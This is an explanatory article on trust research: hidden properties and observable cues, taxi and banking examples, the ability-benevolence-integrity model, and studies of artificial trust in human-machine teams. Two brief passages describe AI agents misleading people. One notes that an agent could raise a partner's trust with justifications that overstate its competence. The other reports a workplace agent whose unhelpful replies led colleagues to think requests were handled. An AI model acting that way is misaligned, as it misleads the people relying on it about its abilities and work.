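# Hidden characteristics and observable cues in trust research: inferring a teammate's trustworthiness from its behaviour

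## What trust research means by hidden properties and observable cues

Trust research studies how one party comes to depend on another whose inner qualities it cannot inspect. Sociologists and economists began with dealings between people, such as loans, taxi rides and used-car sales. Computer scientists then borrowed their vocabulary, first for software agents and later for teams of people and machines. Much of this work distinguishes a teammate's hidden properties, which are the skills, motives and principles that shape what it will do, from observable cues such as its behaviour, words and appearance. Whoever depends on the teammate perceives only the cues and must infer the hidden properties from them.

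A robot and a firefighter might search a collapsed building together. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) includes search-and-rescue robots among the machines that people are coming to see as teammates rather than tools. Suppose the robot finds a victim behind a blocked stairwell. It can clear the passage slowly itself, or leave the job to the firefighter and continue searching. To decide, it must estimate whether she can move the rubble and whether she will finish the job, based only on how fast she cleared the last passage and whether she answered its last two messages. A minute later, the robot reports that the floor ahead will hold the firefighter's weight, and she has to decide whether to step onto it. She can't see the robot's model of the building, so she has to rely on how its earlier reports turned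 out and how sure this one sounds.

In both exchanges, the *trustor* is the one who must decide, and the *trustee* is the one whose conduct is in question. *Trustworthiness* is the extent to which the trustee actually meets the task's requirements, regardless of what anyone believes. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) adopts the definition of *trust* by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) as the trustor's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor accepts this vulnerability because she expects the trustee to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control the trustee. *Reliance* is the act that may follow, as when the robot drives off and leaves the rubble to the firefighter, or the firefighter steps onto the floor.

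Writers on trust often fail to distinguish it from trustworthiness. Cook, in *Trust in Society*, follows the political theorist Russell Hardin in calling this perhaps the most common flaw in the literature, and observes that there would be no problem of trust if everyone were trustworthy. On this view, much public worry about "declining trust" is worry about a shortage of trustworthy people. The distinction also lets us describe trust as mistaken. People overtrust when they let an incompetent driver take the wheel, which may lead to a crash, and undertrust when they refuse a competent driver and walk home unnecessarily.

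### Krypta and manifesta

The economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta called hidden properties *krypta* and observable cues *manifesta* in their 2001 chapter *Trust in Signs*. Beckert (2005) explains in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* that krypta are a person's actual qualities, and manifesta are the observed signals the trustor uses to decide whether to trust that person.

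Bacharach and Gambetta separate hidden properties from observable cues, or manifesta, because properties such as honesty cannot be seen directly. People who say they could tell at a glance that a man was honest inferred it from a steady look, a firm chin or relaxed shoulders. Benevolence is hidden in the same way and so, less obviously, is identity. A lender who recognises a reliable past borrower sees a face or a signature and infers that this is the same person who paid last time. Bacharach and Gambetta accept that some properties are less deeply hidden than others, but hold that, except in limiting cases, people always infer them from signs. Many kinds of things can serve as manifesta. Beckert's list includes age, skin colour, clothing, body language, speech, investments and corporate logos.

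Being trustworthy is therefore not enough to win trust. People refuse to trust an honest stranger who cannot show his honesty, just as they refuse to trust a crook. Bad character limits how much well-placed trust a community can have, and poor information reduces it further.

Only some hidden properties matter in any one dealing. Bacharach and Gambetta call the qualities that make a trustee trustworthy *t-krypta*, according to Chandrasekharan's (2002) summary of their theory for designers of software agents. These qualities need not be virtues. A taxi passenger may be safe to carry because he is kind, timid, or too rich to bother robbing anyone.

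### The basic trust game

Bacharach and Gambetta use a small game to present their distinction. Beckert notes that Gambetta later applied the framework to taxi drivers in New York and Belfast. A New York driver may meet twenty to twenty-five strangers in a working day. Nearly all of them just want a ride, but a few want to steal the driver's takings. The driver moves first and either picks the passenger up or refuses. A passenger who gets in then either behaves (pays and does no harm) or exploits the driver. The taxi payoffs in the table are illustrative, and the driver's comes first in each pair.

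| | Driver picks up, passenger behaves | Driver picks up, passenger exploits | Driver refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good passenger | 3, 2 | −3, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Bad passenger | 3, 1 | −3, 4 | 0, 0 |

The driver's payoffs are the same in both rows, but what the passenger wants once he is in the car differs. A bad passenger gets 4 from exploiting and 1 from behaving, so he exploits. A good one gets 2 from behaving and −4 from exploiting, so he behaves. In Chandrasekharan's summary, a trustee's *raw* payoffs reflect only self-interest, while the *all-in* payoffs also count conscience, internalised norms and character. The hidden property in this game is whatever makes the passenger's payoff from exploiting −4 instead of 4.

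If the driver knew which row she was in, she would have nothing left to work out. With a good passenger 3 beats 0, and with a bad one 0 beats −3. She does not know, so let p be the probability, as she judges it, that this passenger is good. Picking him up brings her on average

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3,

and refusing brings her 0. Picking up therefore pays only if 6p − 3 > 0, that is, if p is greater than one half.

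The threshold is one half only because the gain and the loss were set equal. For a gain of G and a loss of L, it is L / (G + L). A driver can lose far more than a fare, and at least 250 livery-cab drivers were murdered in New York City between 1990 and May 2002. If the loss is 297 and the gain is still 3, the driver needs p above 0.99. Even if 98 in every 100 passengers are harmless, she loses on average by stopping for all of them, so she has to find out something about each passenger rather than rely on the average.

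The threshold also depends on the value of refusing. If the victim behind the stairwell gets worse by the minute, refusing to hand over the rubble may be worth −2 to the robot instead of 0, and with the other numbers unchanged the threshold drops from one half to one sixth. The firefighter is no more capable than before, and the robot's estimate of her has not changed. Centeio Jorge and colleagues similarly note that, in an emergency, a person may let someone carry a victim even if they would not choose that person given more time. Reliance can therefore change while trust stays the same, so a trustor's act is poor evidence of what the trustor believed.

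Bacharach and Gambetta call whether a trustee is the good or the bad type the *primary problem* of trust. The driver judges this from manifesta, so she also faces the *secondary problem* of whether the manifesta are genuine. Cook, introducing the volume that contains their chapter, reports that they see this secondary problem as the central problem of trust.

In the table, a bad passenger earns 0 on the kerb and 4 in the car, while a good passenger gains only 2 by getting in, so the bad passenger has the stronger motive to look good. A *mimic* is a trustee who lacks a property and deliberately displays the cues of having it. Beckert concludes more generally from the payoffs that a trustee profits from being trusted whether or not he means to honour the trust, so he has a motive to influence the trustor's impression beforehand. On this view, the game starts with the trustee's attempt to do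 so rather than with the trustor's choice.

The sociologist James Coleman retold a banking story that raises both problems. A Norwegian ship owner telephones the merchant bank Hambros in London and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, because a repair yard in Amsterdam will not release his ship without it. The manager sends the instruction to pay while the man is still on the line. A young trainee asks how the manager knows that the owner will repay the money, and how he knows the caller was the owner, since voices are easy to imitate. The manager can answer the first question because he has long known the owner, who wants to keep doing business with the bank and will repay. That acquaintance helps with the second question only if something in the call identified the caller. Coleman recorded the trainee's question about the voice but did not pursue it, and Gambetta complains that most later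 research on trust also passed over it.

Bacharach and Gambetta use signalling theory to argue that an observable cue (one of the manifesta) is reliable evidence of hidden properties (krypta) if honest trustees can produce it and a mimic would lose more by faking it than he could gain. Beckert expects a much looser link. He argues that modern markets produce more kinds of signal than anyone can interpret, and that trustees who know what is at stake invest in ever more of them. He also takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta the possibility that a dishonest trustee will invest more in looking trustworthy than an honest one, in which case both look alike. The trustor knows all this and may fall into what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a "demoralizing oscillation of interpretation", suspecting a trap one moment and feeling paranoid the next. Beckert concludes that trust works like a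 tranquilliser, letting people act although the doubt remains. But he grants that the strength of the correlation between krypta and manifesta is an empirical question, and he gives no estimate of it. His argument is a reason not to assume a strong correlation in advance, but it does not rule one out.

Mimicry matters only once a driver has both the right hidden property and the right sign for it. She may start from the wrong property, for instance by believing that people born under Scorpio are dangerous, and then reading its signs well doesn't help. Or she may have a sensible property in mind but use the wrong sign. A Catholic driver in Belfast had reason to fear a sectarian attack and so to care whether a young man was Protestant, but could not tell from the spacing of his eyes, despite a local belief that Catholics' eyes are closer together. Mistaken distrust is harder to correct than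 mistaken trust, because a driver who never stops for a certain kind of passenger never learns that most of them would have paid.

### Signs and signals

Observable cues include signs and signals. A *sign* is a perceptible feature that can change an observer's belief without the bearer displaying it for that purpose. For example, a firefighter's even breathing after four flights of stairs is a sign of fitness. A *signal* is a feature that the bearer displays on purpose to make the observer think something more likely, as when the firefighter calls out that she can take the next job.

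A sign turns into a signal once its bearer learns what others infer from it. A man may not know that people can tell from his accent where he grew up until somebody treats him differently because of it. After that, he can exaggerate it or hide it. Hiding it is also a signal, since a person who covers up a bad sign in effect displays its absence. Bacharach and Gambetta treat this kind of deceptive camouflage as a special case of mimicry.

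It is hard for trustors to protect themselves by believing signs and discounting signals, because honest people also use signals. A harmless passenger whose looks put drivers off may carry his leather jacket over his arm to show that it conceals no weapon. The black American writer Lawrence Otis Graham described waving a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get taxis to stop, though a robber could buy the same newspaper. Some honest passengers therefore use the mimic's own tricks to get close enough to the driver to offer better proof. Skilled mimics try to make a signal pass for a sign, something that an ordinary passenger would carry without thinking.

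When the teammate is a machine, it is less clear whose purpose makes a cue a signal. The whine of a failing motor is clearly a sign, but the confident wording of the robot's report about the floor seems more like a signal, and the people who intended its effect may be the absent engineers who chose it. Chandrasekharan similarly argues that the trust problem between software agents reduces to one between humans, because people are ultimately accountable for what an agent does.

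### How the terms reached machines

Computing researchers adopted the vocabulary almost at once. In 2001, the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and the information systems researcher Yao-Hua Tan edited a volume on trust and deception in virtual societies. It included a chapter by Bacharach and Gambetta, as well as *Social Trust*, in which Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) set out their own cognitive account. The setting was *multi-agent systems*, in which programs with their own goals hand tasks to one another, often without earlier contact.

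Deception was still part of the problem at this stage. Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, held that artificial agents dealing with people must be able to reason about their deceptive actions. Chandrasekharan restated the secondary problem as a *representational gap* between an agent's internal state and what it expresses. The gap is small for a dog, which is usually friendly when it wags its tail, and can be wider for a stranger, who may smile without being friendly. He wanted the gap to be small for software agents too, and sketched a programming language in which an agent could claim only the competence its programmer had built into it. An identifier would trace every agent back to the machine that compiled it, so that someone would be held responsible for a false claim.

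The fullest formal treatment, *From Manifesta to Krypta* by Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, defines krypta as the internal features of an agent that determine its behaviour and that others cannot observe, and manifesta as its external, observable features. It treats trust as a relation between a trustor X, a trustee Y, a task τ, the environment E and X's goal. Trust rests on X's beliefs that Y *can* do the task, that Y *will* do it, and that outside conditions favour it. The strengths of these beliefs together determine a degree of trust, and X delegates the task when that degree exceeds a threshold σ, which depends partly on how much the goal is worth. X uses manifesta to place Y in a category, and infers from the category whether Y can and will do the task. For example, an agent that looks like a surgeon probably has a surgeon's skills.

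Falcone and colleagues explicitly exclude manifesta that are deceptive or that the trustor perceives wrongly, so in their model a cue is always a clue to the krypta behind it, though it can be a vague one. In their simulated medical world, for example, knowing that an agent is a surgeon of the better grade only places its manual skill between 85 and 100 on a scale of 100. The restriction is reasonable for studying inference from categories, because it leaves imprecision as the only fault in the evidence. But it removes the secondary problem by assumption, so good results in such a simulation carry over to a team only to the extent that nobody in the team has a reason to pretend.

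The meaning of krypta had also shifted. The taxi game is about temptation, because any passenger is able to sit still and pay, and the driver wonders only whether he will. A surgeon agent's krypta are largely matters of skill, which good will can't replace. Researchers at Delft University of Technology included both willingness and skill when they applied the terms to teams of people and machines. In *Assessing artificial trust in human-agent teams*, Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022) define *artificial trust* as a machine's beliefs about a human teammate's competence and willingness, and ask which krypta underlie these and which manifesta reveal them. In a later paper, *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman describe the two as whether someone *can* do a task and whether they *will*.

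Their 2024 chapter with van Zoelen and others writes the relation as

T(x, y, τ, E) = Bₓ(TW(y, τ, E; x)).

Here x's trust in y is x's belief, B, about y's trustworthiness, TW, for task τ. E now stands for the make-up of the team, and TW includes x because a trustee may be benevolent towards one partner and indifferent to another. Trust is *appropriate* when x's belief equals y's actual trustworthiness. Either x or y can be the machine, though Beckert, for example, restricts trust to people and corporate actors. He writes that one can trust a bank but not a bicycle, and that someone who trusts an aeroplane really trusts its mechanics. The formula doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because it requires only a trustee with properties that bear on the task and a trustor that can be wrong about them.

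This formula has no term for deception, but the chapter comes close to the subject when it discusses how a machine could influence a person's trust. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that an agent which finds that its human partner underrates it could raise her trust by starting to justify its instructions. In Bacharach and Gambetta's terms, these justifications are a signal. They would correct her belief if the agent is as good as they imply but mislead her if it is worse, and she would need some other cue to tell which is true.

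Cues can also mislead when nobody is pretending, which is the other possibility Falcone and colleagues set aside. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes workplace teams that had an AI agent in their shared chat. People found it hard to decide how far to trust the agent, even when they built up trust step by step, because its abilities were uneven and its workings were opaque. The agent also reacted unprompted to requests for help. Colleagues took the reaction to mean that somebody was dealing with the request, so they kept quiet. One participant complained that the "somebody" was the agent, and that it was not helping at all.

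## Deciding which hidden properties matter for the task

Before looking for evidence about a teammate, an assessor has to decide which hidden properties the particular task requires. For the firefighter to clear the rubble, she has to be strong enough and know which beam she can pull out without bringing down the rest. The robot therefore needs evidence of her strength and knowledge, but not of whether she pays her debts.

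Bacharach and Gambetta assume that every trustor begins with some idea of which hidden properties matter for the task. A few properties, such as honesty or concern for the long run, make a person trustworthy in many dealings. Others matter in very few. Love of children, for example, is a good reason to hire someone as a babysitter but not to lend them money. People can also be dependable in one respect and few others. The mafioso Tony Spilotro separated from his wife, yet his son Vincent could count on him to come home every day and cook breakfast.

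The same trait can make a trustee safe for one task and useless for another. A lazy or physically disabled taxi passenger, like a timid one, may be safe to carry, because robbery takes energy and dexterity as well as courage. But a lazy firefighter would not clear the rubble. The driver mainly needs her passenger not to harm her, so it is enough for the passenger to lack either the motive or the means. The robot needs the firefighter to do work, which requires both.

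### Why a single probability is not enough

The taxi game reduced everything the driver believed about a passenger to one number, p. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that such a number obscures what a trustor most needs to know. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that the word "trust" adds nothing to the calculation of risk in commerce. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, rather than how probable it is that the boy will assault her. He ignores the boy's artistic talent and the colour of his car. A theory that contains only probabilities cannot explain why he asks about some facts and ignores others.

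The robot also cannot tell from the number alone how to respond to its doubt. Suppose it puts the chance that the firefighter will clear the passage at 0.6. She may be certain to try but have a 0.6 chance of succeeding, or she may be easily strong enough but have a 0.6 chance of staying with the job. In the first case the robot should bring her a crowbar, and in the second it should tell her that someone is trapped behind the rubble. If the doubt arises because the stairwell is filling with smoke, neither a crowbar nor encouragement will help. For this reason Castelfranchi and Falcone treat competence, willingness and outside conditions separately.

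Castelfranchi and Falcone also object to Bacharach and Gambetta's definition of trust, which covers only cases where trusting someone gives that person a selfish reason to let the trustor down. The restriction has a purpose, since a taxi driver would not need to tell good passengers from bad ones if both gained by behaving well. But partners in a joint plan depend on each other even when neither could gain by defecting, and they point out that a partner may welcome being relied on as a chance to show what she can do. Their objection matters more for a rescue team than for a taxi driver. The firefighter has no reason to want the victim left behind, so an assessor who looked only for temptation would overlook her injured shoulder.

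### Three lists compared

The most widely used list comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed 23 earlier accounts, which listed between one and ten properties each, and reduced these properties to three.

*Ability* is the set of skills that gives the trustee influence in a specific domain, so a fine technical analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to a particular trustor, aside from any profit motive. *Integrity* means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A colleague who always pursues profit at any cost is consistent, but only a trustor who accepts that principle would consider the colleague to have integrity.

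Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor to show that a person can have some of ability, benevolence and integrity without the others. An employee is deciding whether to confess a mistake to a senior manager. A manager who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to the employee may use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. One who is fond of the employee but inept may tell the wrong people and damage the employee's career. A third manager is generous to this employee but dishonest with others. The employee has seen only kindness but may wonder how long it will last, and Mayer and colleagues leave open whether the employee would trust the manager.

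The main argument for the list is that it covers a lot with only three properties. The ten conditions of trust proposed by the management scholar John Butler all fit under them: competence under ability; loyalty, openness, receptivity and availability under benevolence; and consistency, discreetness, fairness, promise-keeping and integrity under integrity. The list also has support from a field study. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, studied one workforce for 14 months, during which the introduction of a more acceptable appraisal system raised employees' trust in top management. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link between employees' views of the system and their trust.

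It is less clear how ability, benevolence and integrity work together. Sondern and Hertel (2024), in *Revisiting the classic ABI model of trustworthiness*, ran two experiments with 1,058 participants in total, one using descriptions of negotiations and the other a decision game over several rounds. A counterpart's benevolence predicted trust in both, but how strongly it did so depended on the counterpart's integrity in the negotiation experiment and on the counterpart's ability in the game. An assessor who scores the three properties separately and adds up the results would miss this interaction, and no single correction would fix the problem because the pattern changed with the setting.

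*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) replaced the three components with performance, process and purpose for machines. *Performance* is what the automation does and how well it has achieved the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. The firefighter might know that the robot's last nine floor reports were right (performance), that it estimates a floor's strength from how the surface looks (process), and that its makers meant it for houses rather than factories (purpose). On a factory floor with hidden corrosion, the last two facts should worry her even if the robot's record is good. But operators may not consider process and purpose. In two experiments with a simulated process-control plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators'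 trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed.

The table sets the lists side by side, with competence, willingness and external conditions in the third column.

| Question about the teammate | Organisations | Software agents | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task? | Ability | Competence | Performance |
| Is it well disposed towards the trustor? | Benevolence | Part of willingness | Purpose |
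| Does it follow acceptable principles or methods? | Integrity | Part of willingness | Process |
| Will the surroundings allow it to succeed? | No component | External conditions | Part of process and purpose |

The rows match only roughly, because willingness is wider than benevolence and integrity combined. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe benevolence as an intention to adopt the trustor's goals. That is one source of willingness, but others include pay, orders, fear and a quick weighing of pros and cons. A passenger who pays because he fears the police is willing without being benevolent. The source hardly matters for a single ride, but it matters when conditions change, because a firefighter who works only while her captain is watching will stop when the captain leaves.

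Mayer and colleagues count unreliability against integrity, while Lee and See place reliability under performance. A person who misses appointments may have broken her word, but a sensor that misses readings is just a poor sensor. Lee and See's process category also matches integrity poorly, since an algorithm that doesn't suit the situation looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of principle.

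The table omits predictability because Mayer and colleagues argue that it is not enough for trust. A boss who punishes everyone who brings bad news is perfectly predictable, so employees keep bad news from that boss. *Whom Do We Trust?* includes predictability, along with competence and responsiveness to the trustor, but it requires the trustee both to do regularly what the trustor counts on and to have the relevant reasons for doing it.

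Competence, willingness and external conditions are the best properties to consider first for a particular task, because a doubt about each calls for a different remedy. Distinguishing benevolence from integrity is useful when the source of a teammate's willingness might not last. Process and purpose matter when a machine is about to work outside the conditions in which it built its record.

### Whether people see two properties, three or one

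Psychologists disagree about how many of these properties people distinguish when they judge someone. In 1995, the same year the three-part model appeared, the management scholar Daniel McAllister published a rival model with two parts. *Cognition-based* trust rests on a person's dependability, and *affect-based* trust on emotional bonds. Later researchers turned it into a two-factor account of trustworthiness by putting ability and integrity on the cognitive side and benevolence on the affective side. The properties are hard to separate under either account, because ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity all correlated with one another above 0.60 when the psychologist Jason Colquitt and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2007.

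Lee, Alarcon and Capiola (2022), in *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, compared the accounts directly. They recruited employed adults in the United States through an online platform and kept 484 responses after removing 85 that were careless or incomplete. Each participant rated their own supervisor on 28 statements, 17 from a questionnaire for the three-part model (ability, benevolence and integrity) and 11 from McAllister's (cognition and affect). They then tested which grouping of the statements best reproduced the correlations among the answers. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit, one factor scored 0.80, and two and three factors scored 0.85 each. In the best model, which scored 0.92, each answer reflects a general impression of the supervisor plus a smaller, separate contribution from ability, benevolence or integrity. The same design with cognition and affect scored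 0.91.

The three-part model fit the data better, but only narrowly. The general impression accounted for 76 percent of the variation that the statements shared, against 4 percent for ability, 10 for benevolence and 8 for integrity. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers interested in overall trustworthiness can reasonably treat it as one thing.

Yet the three specific factors, though small, predicted outcomes that the general factor barely predicted. The general factor explained none of the variation in how often employees admitted to harmful conduct at work, such as covering up mistakes. Adding the specific factors raised the explained variation to 43 percent, though only integrity had a significant effect. For employees' intention to quit, the explained variation rose from 3 to 22 percent.

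The integrity result calls for caution because only two statements were strongly tied to that factor. One described the supervisor's behaviour as inconsistent, and the other suggested that people would monitor the supervisor more closely if they knew more. These were also the only negatively worded statements among the 28. Respondents who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement would agree with both and also admit to more misconduct, which could produce the correlation even if perceived integrity played no part. Lee and colleagues themselves suspect flaws in the scales.

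The study concerns the structure of people's impressions. Employees may form one overall view of a boss who is in fact brilliant and unscrupulous. An assessor who asks them for a single trust rating will get that overall view, which won't show whether to double-check the boss's sums or the boss's promises. Lee and colleagues mention a possible middle position, in which people rely on a general impression until something makes them wary, and only then consider ability, benevolence and integrity one by one.

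### Trustworthy by whose standard?

After choosing the properties, the assessor must decide how much of each is enough. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, include this decision in their definition of trustworthiness. They liken a trustor's standards to a list of requirements. A system's *characteristics* are facts about it that don't depend on who is assessing it. Its *actual trustworthiness* is the degree to which those facts meet a given trustor's requirements for a given task at a given time. Its *perceived trustworthiness* is the trustor's estimate, based on the available cues, of how well it meets those requirements.

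Suppose two people each require a diagnostic system to be more accurate than they would be alone. A novice might be satisfied with 85 percent accuracy, while an expert would need 95 percent. A system that is right 90 percent of the time is then trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert, even if both judge its accuracy correctly.

Two people can also have the same standard, but a system may meet it for only one of them. Schlicker and colleagues describe two users, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a classifier to identify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 percent accuracy. It achieves 95 percent on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first user. An average can hide this difference. If nine in ten test images showed light skin, overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80 = 93.5 percent, which is above the standard even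 though the classifier is not accurate enough for the user with dark skin.

Other writers place trustworthiness wholly in the trustee. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) calls it "an objective property of the trustee" and contrasts it with the trustor's subjective belief. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues also describe it as an objective attribute.

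Much of this disagreement disappears when the terms are spelled out. For a single requirement, let c(y, x, τ) be how well trustee y performs task τ for trustor x, and let s(x, τ) be the level that x requires. Then y is trustworthy for x at τ when

c(y, x, τ) ≥ s(x, τ).

For any given trustor and task, there is a fact about whether this holds, and x can be wrong about it. This preserves the difference between being trustworthy and seeming so, which the objective view was meant to protect. The melanoma example fits the objective view easily, because the classifier's accuracy on dark skin is a fact about the classifier, but the example of the novice and the expert requires a standard that varies with the trustor.

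The objective and relative definitions of trustworthiness still differ over what happens when the standard changes. Schlicker and colleagues accept that trustors who lower their standards raise the system's actual trustworthiness, and they think lowering them can be sensible for people who expect machines to be nearly perfect. But under this definition, a hospital that cut its requirement from 95 percent to 85 could make an untrustworthy classifier trustworthy without correcting any diagnoses. On the objective view, the classifier is as bad as before. A defender of the relative definition can answer that the hospital's standard is now too low, and that the classifier still does not meet the requirements of the patients, who bear the risk. This answer works only if assessors report whose standard they used and the figures behind their verdict.

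People can use the same word for different standards. In another example from Schlicker and colleagues, Alice and Bob both require a system to be fair, but Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, while Bob means that it should give more to those who contribute more. They could agree on every fact about how the system divides work and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy.

### Whether a machine can be benevolent

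Few people doubt that a machine can have ability, but benevolence and integrity are harder to attribute to one because they seem to require something that cares or holds principles. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, reports that most philosophers who have considered the question deny that machines can be trustworthy at all. They distinguish trust from *mere reliance*, which the philosopher Katherine Hawley illustrated with a glass vase. If a friend promises to look after the vase and carelessly breaks it, its owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under it, the owner can be upset, but feeling betrayed would make no sense. The majority view treats an AI system like the shelf, as something people can rely on but that cannot be trustworthy.

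The philosopher Karen Jones, whom Donati quotes, defines B as trustworthy for A in some domain if B is competent there and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as A expects. Engineers could program the rescue robot to scan a floor twice whenever a firefighter is about to step onto it. In one sense, the firefighter's dependence would then give the robot a reason for extra care, since it makes the robot check more carefully. Critics would reply that the robot is not aware of anyone's trust and so cannot betray it. They disagree about whether benevolence requires awareness of another's interests or only that those interests help produce the behaviour.

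Team researchers mostly adopt the functional view without arguing for it. Ulfert and colleagues apply ability, benevolence and integrity to both human and AI team members, and describe benevolence as concern for the good of the team. They say developers try to show that AI teammates have integrity and benevolence by having them explain their decisions. However, an explanation is only a cue to such concern and cannot create it. Ulfert and colleagues also cite early findings that people judge benevolence differently in machines and in humans. These findings bear on how such cues work, but don't settle which hidden properties the cues reflect.

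Lee and See take a third position, arguing that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. Their list therefore replaces the organisational list's benevolence with purpose. Schlicker and colleagues reach a similar position by treating benevolence and integrity as facets of a system's trustworthiness and counting the company behind the system among its characteristics.

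Treating the robot and its maker as one is convenient but loses information, because the two can differ. Well-meaning engineers may build a robot whose route planner gives no weight to a person's safety, and a company that cares only about sales may build one that protects people carefully because accidents are expensive. To predict the next floor report, a person needs to know how the robot as built weighs a false assurance against a needless delay. The maker's motives matter more over a longer period, for example when the company decides whether to send out an update that makes the robot faster and its reports less cautious.

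Donati rejects both the majority view and attempts to extend the full concept of human trust to machines. She argues that dealings with systems whose decisions can seriously harm people have a moral side that reliance on a shelf lacks, though she leaves open how to describe it. Her point matters more for deciding who owes an apology than for deciding what to measure. If the floor gives way, the firefighter may have no use for an apology from the robot, but can fairly demand one from the people who sent it into a factory knowing it was never meant for one.

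## Turning hidden properties into behaviour that can be measured

The rescue robot must choose which behaviour to measure as evidence of the firefighter's strength and goodwill. The time she takes to clear a passage is a plausible measure of strength. Goodwill is harder to measure because the robot can log only particular acts, such as whether she answers its calls, and people answer calls for many reasons. Centeio Jorge and colleagues worked through this whole problem in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, a study in which 54 people fetched products for two artificial agents in a simulated supermarket. Several of their measures failed, for reasons that would also apply to the rescue robot.

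Centeio Jorge and colleagues knew of no direct way to observe willingness, so they looked for cues of ability, benevolence and integrity instead. In the conceptual model that preceded the full paper, they linked ability to competence, and benevolence and integrity to willingness. They later linked ability to willingness as well, which makes sense if people are more willing to do what they are good at.

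The candidate cues came from research on human teams. Able teammates finish tasks successfully, work thoroughly and use their tools properly. Benevolent teammates help with a colleague's task or complete it. Teammates with integrity keep their word, treat others fairly and make themselves available, though some researchers count availability and commitment as evidence of benevolence instead.

### Two agents in a supermarket

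Each participant joined an online call from home, practised with a researcher and then played for ten minutes. The screen showed a supermarket as a grid of aisles. Two agents, X and Z, stood beside their baskets, and each displayed a product that an imaginary customer had ordered. The participant pressed a button to help one of them, walked through the aisles to find the product, brought it back and pressed "Collected". Participants could also press "Give up". If they pressed "Collected" without having fetched the product, the software logged it as a lie.

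Accepting X's request counted as declining Z's. Z then treated its product as already collected by someone else and displayed a new one, so participants could choose freely without leaving an order unfilled. Both agents followed a fixed script and didn't learn during the game, though participants didn't know this.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues chose these features to make the three properties observable. Finding products took some memory and keyboard skill, so it could reveal ability. Two agents asked for help, so participants could favour one, which could reveal benevolence. Participants were also free to lie, quit or treat the agents unequally, which could reveal integrity. They had two scores, so that their own interest could conflict with the team's.

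| | Success | Lie | Give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal score | +10 | +10 | −5 |
| Team score | +10 | −5 | −5 |

These rewards give a participant who can't find a product a reason to lie. Giving up takes 5 points off both the personal and team scores. Lying takes the same 5 points off the team score but adds 10 to the personal score, which leaves the participant 15 points better off than giving up. Someone who cared only about the personal score could score even higher by repeatedly pressing "Help X" and "Collected" without fetching anything.

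The researchers worried that participants would all behave alike in such a simple game. To vary their behaviour, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers changed | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing; participants saw products only from nearby | Ordinary behaviour |
| Ability | Participants saw every product from anywhere in the shop | Faster collection |
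| Benevolence | Participants imagined X as a friend and Z as a newcomer; X shared their colour and spoke in a friendlier way | More help for X |
| Integrity | Participants imagined a temporary job that paid according to their personal score | More lies and more giving up |

The change for the ability group altered the task more than the person. Anyone finds a product faster when the whole shop is visible, so an agent that saw only the faster times would mistake the effect of easier conditions for the participant's skill.

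After the game, participants rated their own ability, their benevolence towards each agent and their integrity, using five statements for each. The researchers adapted the statements from a questionnaire about trust in military teams. One was "As a teammate, I was capable at my jobs", and another was about whether the participant had looked out for agent X. The answers within each set of five agreed well with one another.

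### The formulas on an invented log

The software recorded every product an agent presented, every request a participant accepted and how each accepted task ended. The researchers used these records to calculate eight cues and two outcome measures. The invented log below shows how the calculations work.

Suppose each agent presents 10 tasks. The participant accepts 6 from X, completes 5 and lies about 1. She accepts 4 from Z and completes all 4. Her 9 completed tasks take 540 seconds and 450 steps in total. The shortest route to a product averages 30 steps.

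| Property | Measure | Formula | Invented log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time per task | Time on completed tasks ÷ completed tasks | 540 / 9 = 60 seconds |
| Ability | Moves per task | Steps per completed task ÷ average shortest route | 50 / 30 = 1.67 |
| Ability | Moves per time | Steps per completed task ÷ time per task | 50 / 60 = 0.83 per second |
| Benevolence | Favouritism | Tasks completed for X ÷ tasks completed for both | 5/9 = 0.56 |
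| Integrity | Honesty | Lies to both ÷ tasks accepted from both | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| Integrity | Commitment | Give-ups on both ÷ tasks accepted from both | 0/10 = 0 |
| Integrity | Fairness 1 | Gap between the lie rates for X and Z | 1/6 − 0/4 = 0.17 |
| Integrity | Fairness 2 | Gap between the give-up rates for X and Z | 0/6 − 0/4 = 0 |
| Outcome | Absolute trustworthiness | Tasks completed for X | 5 |
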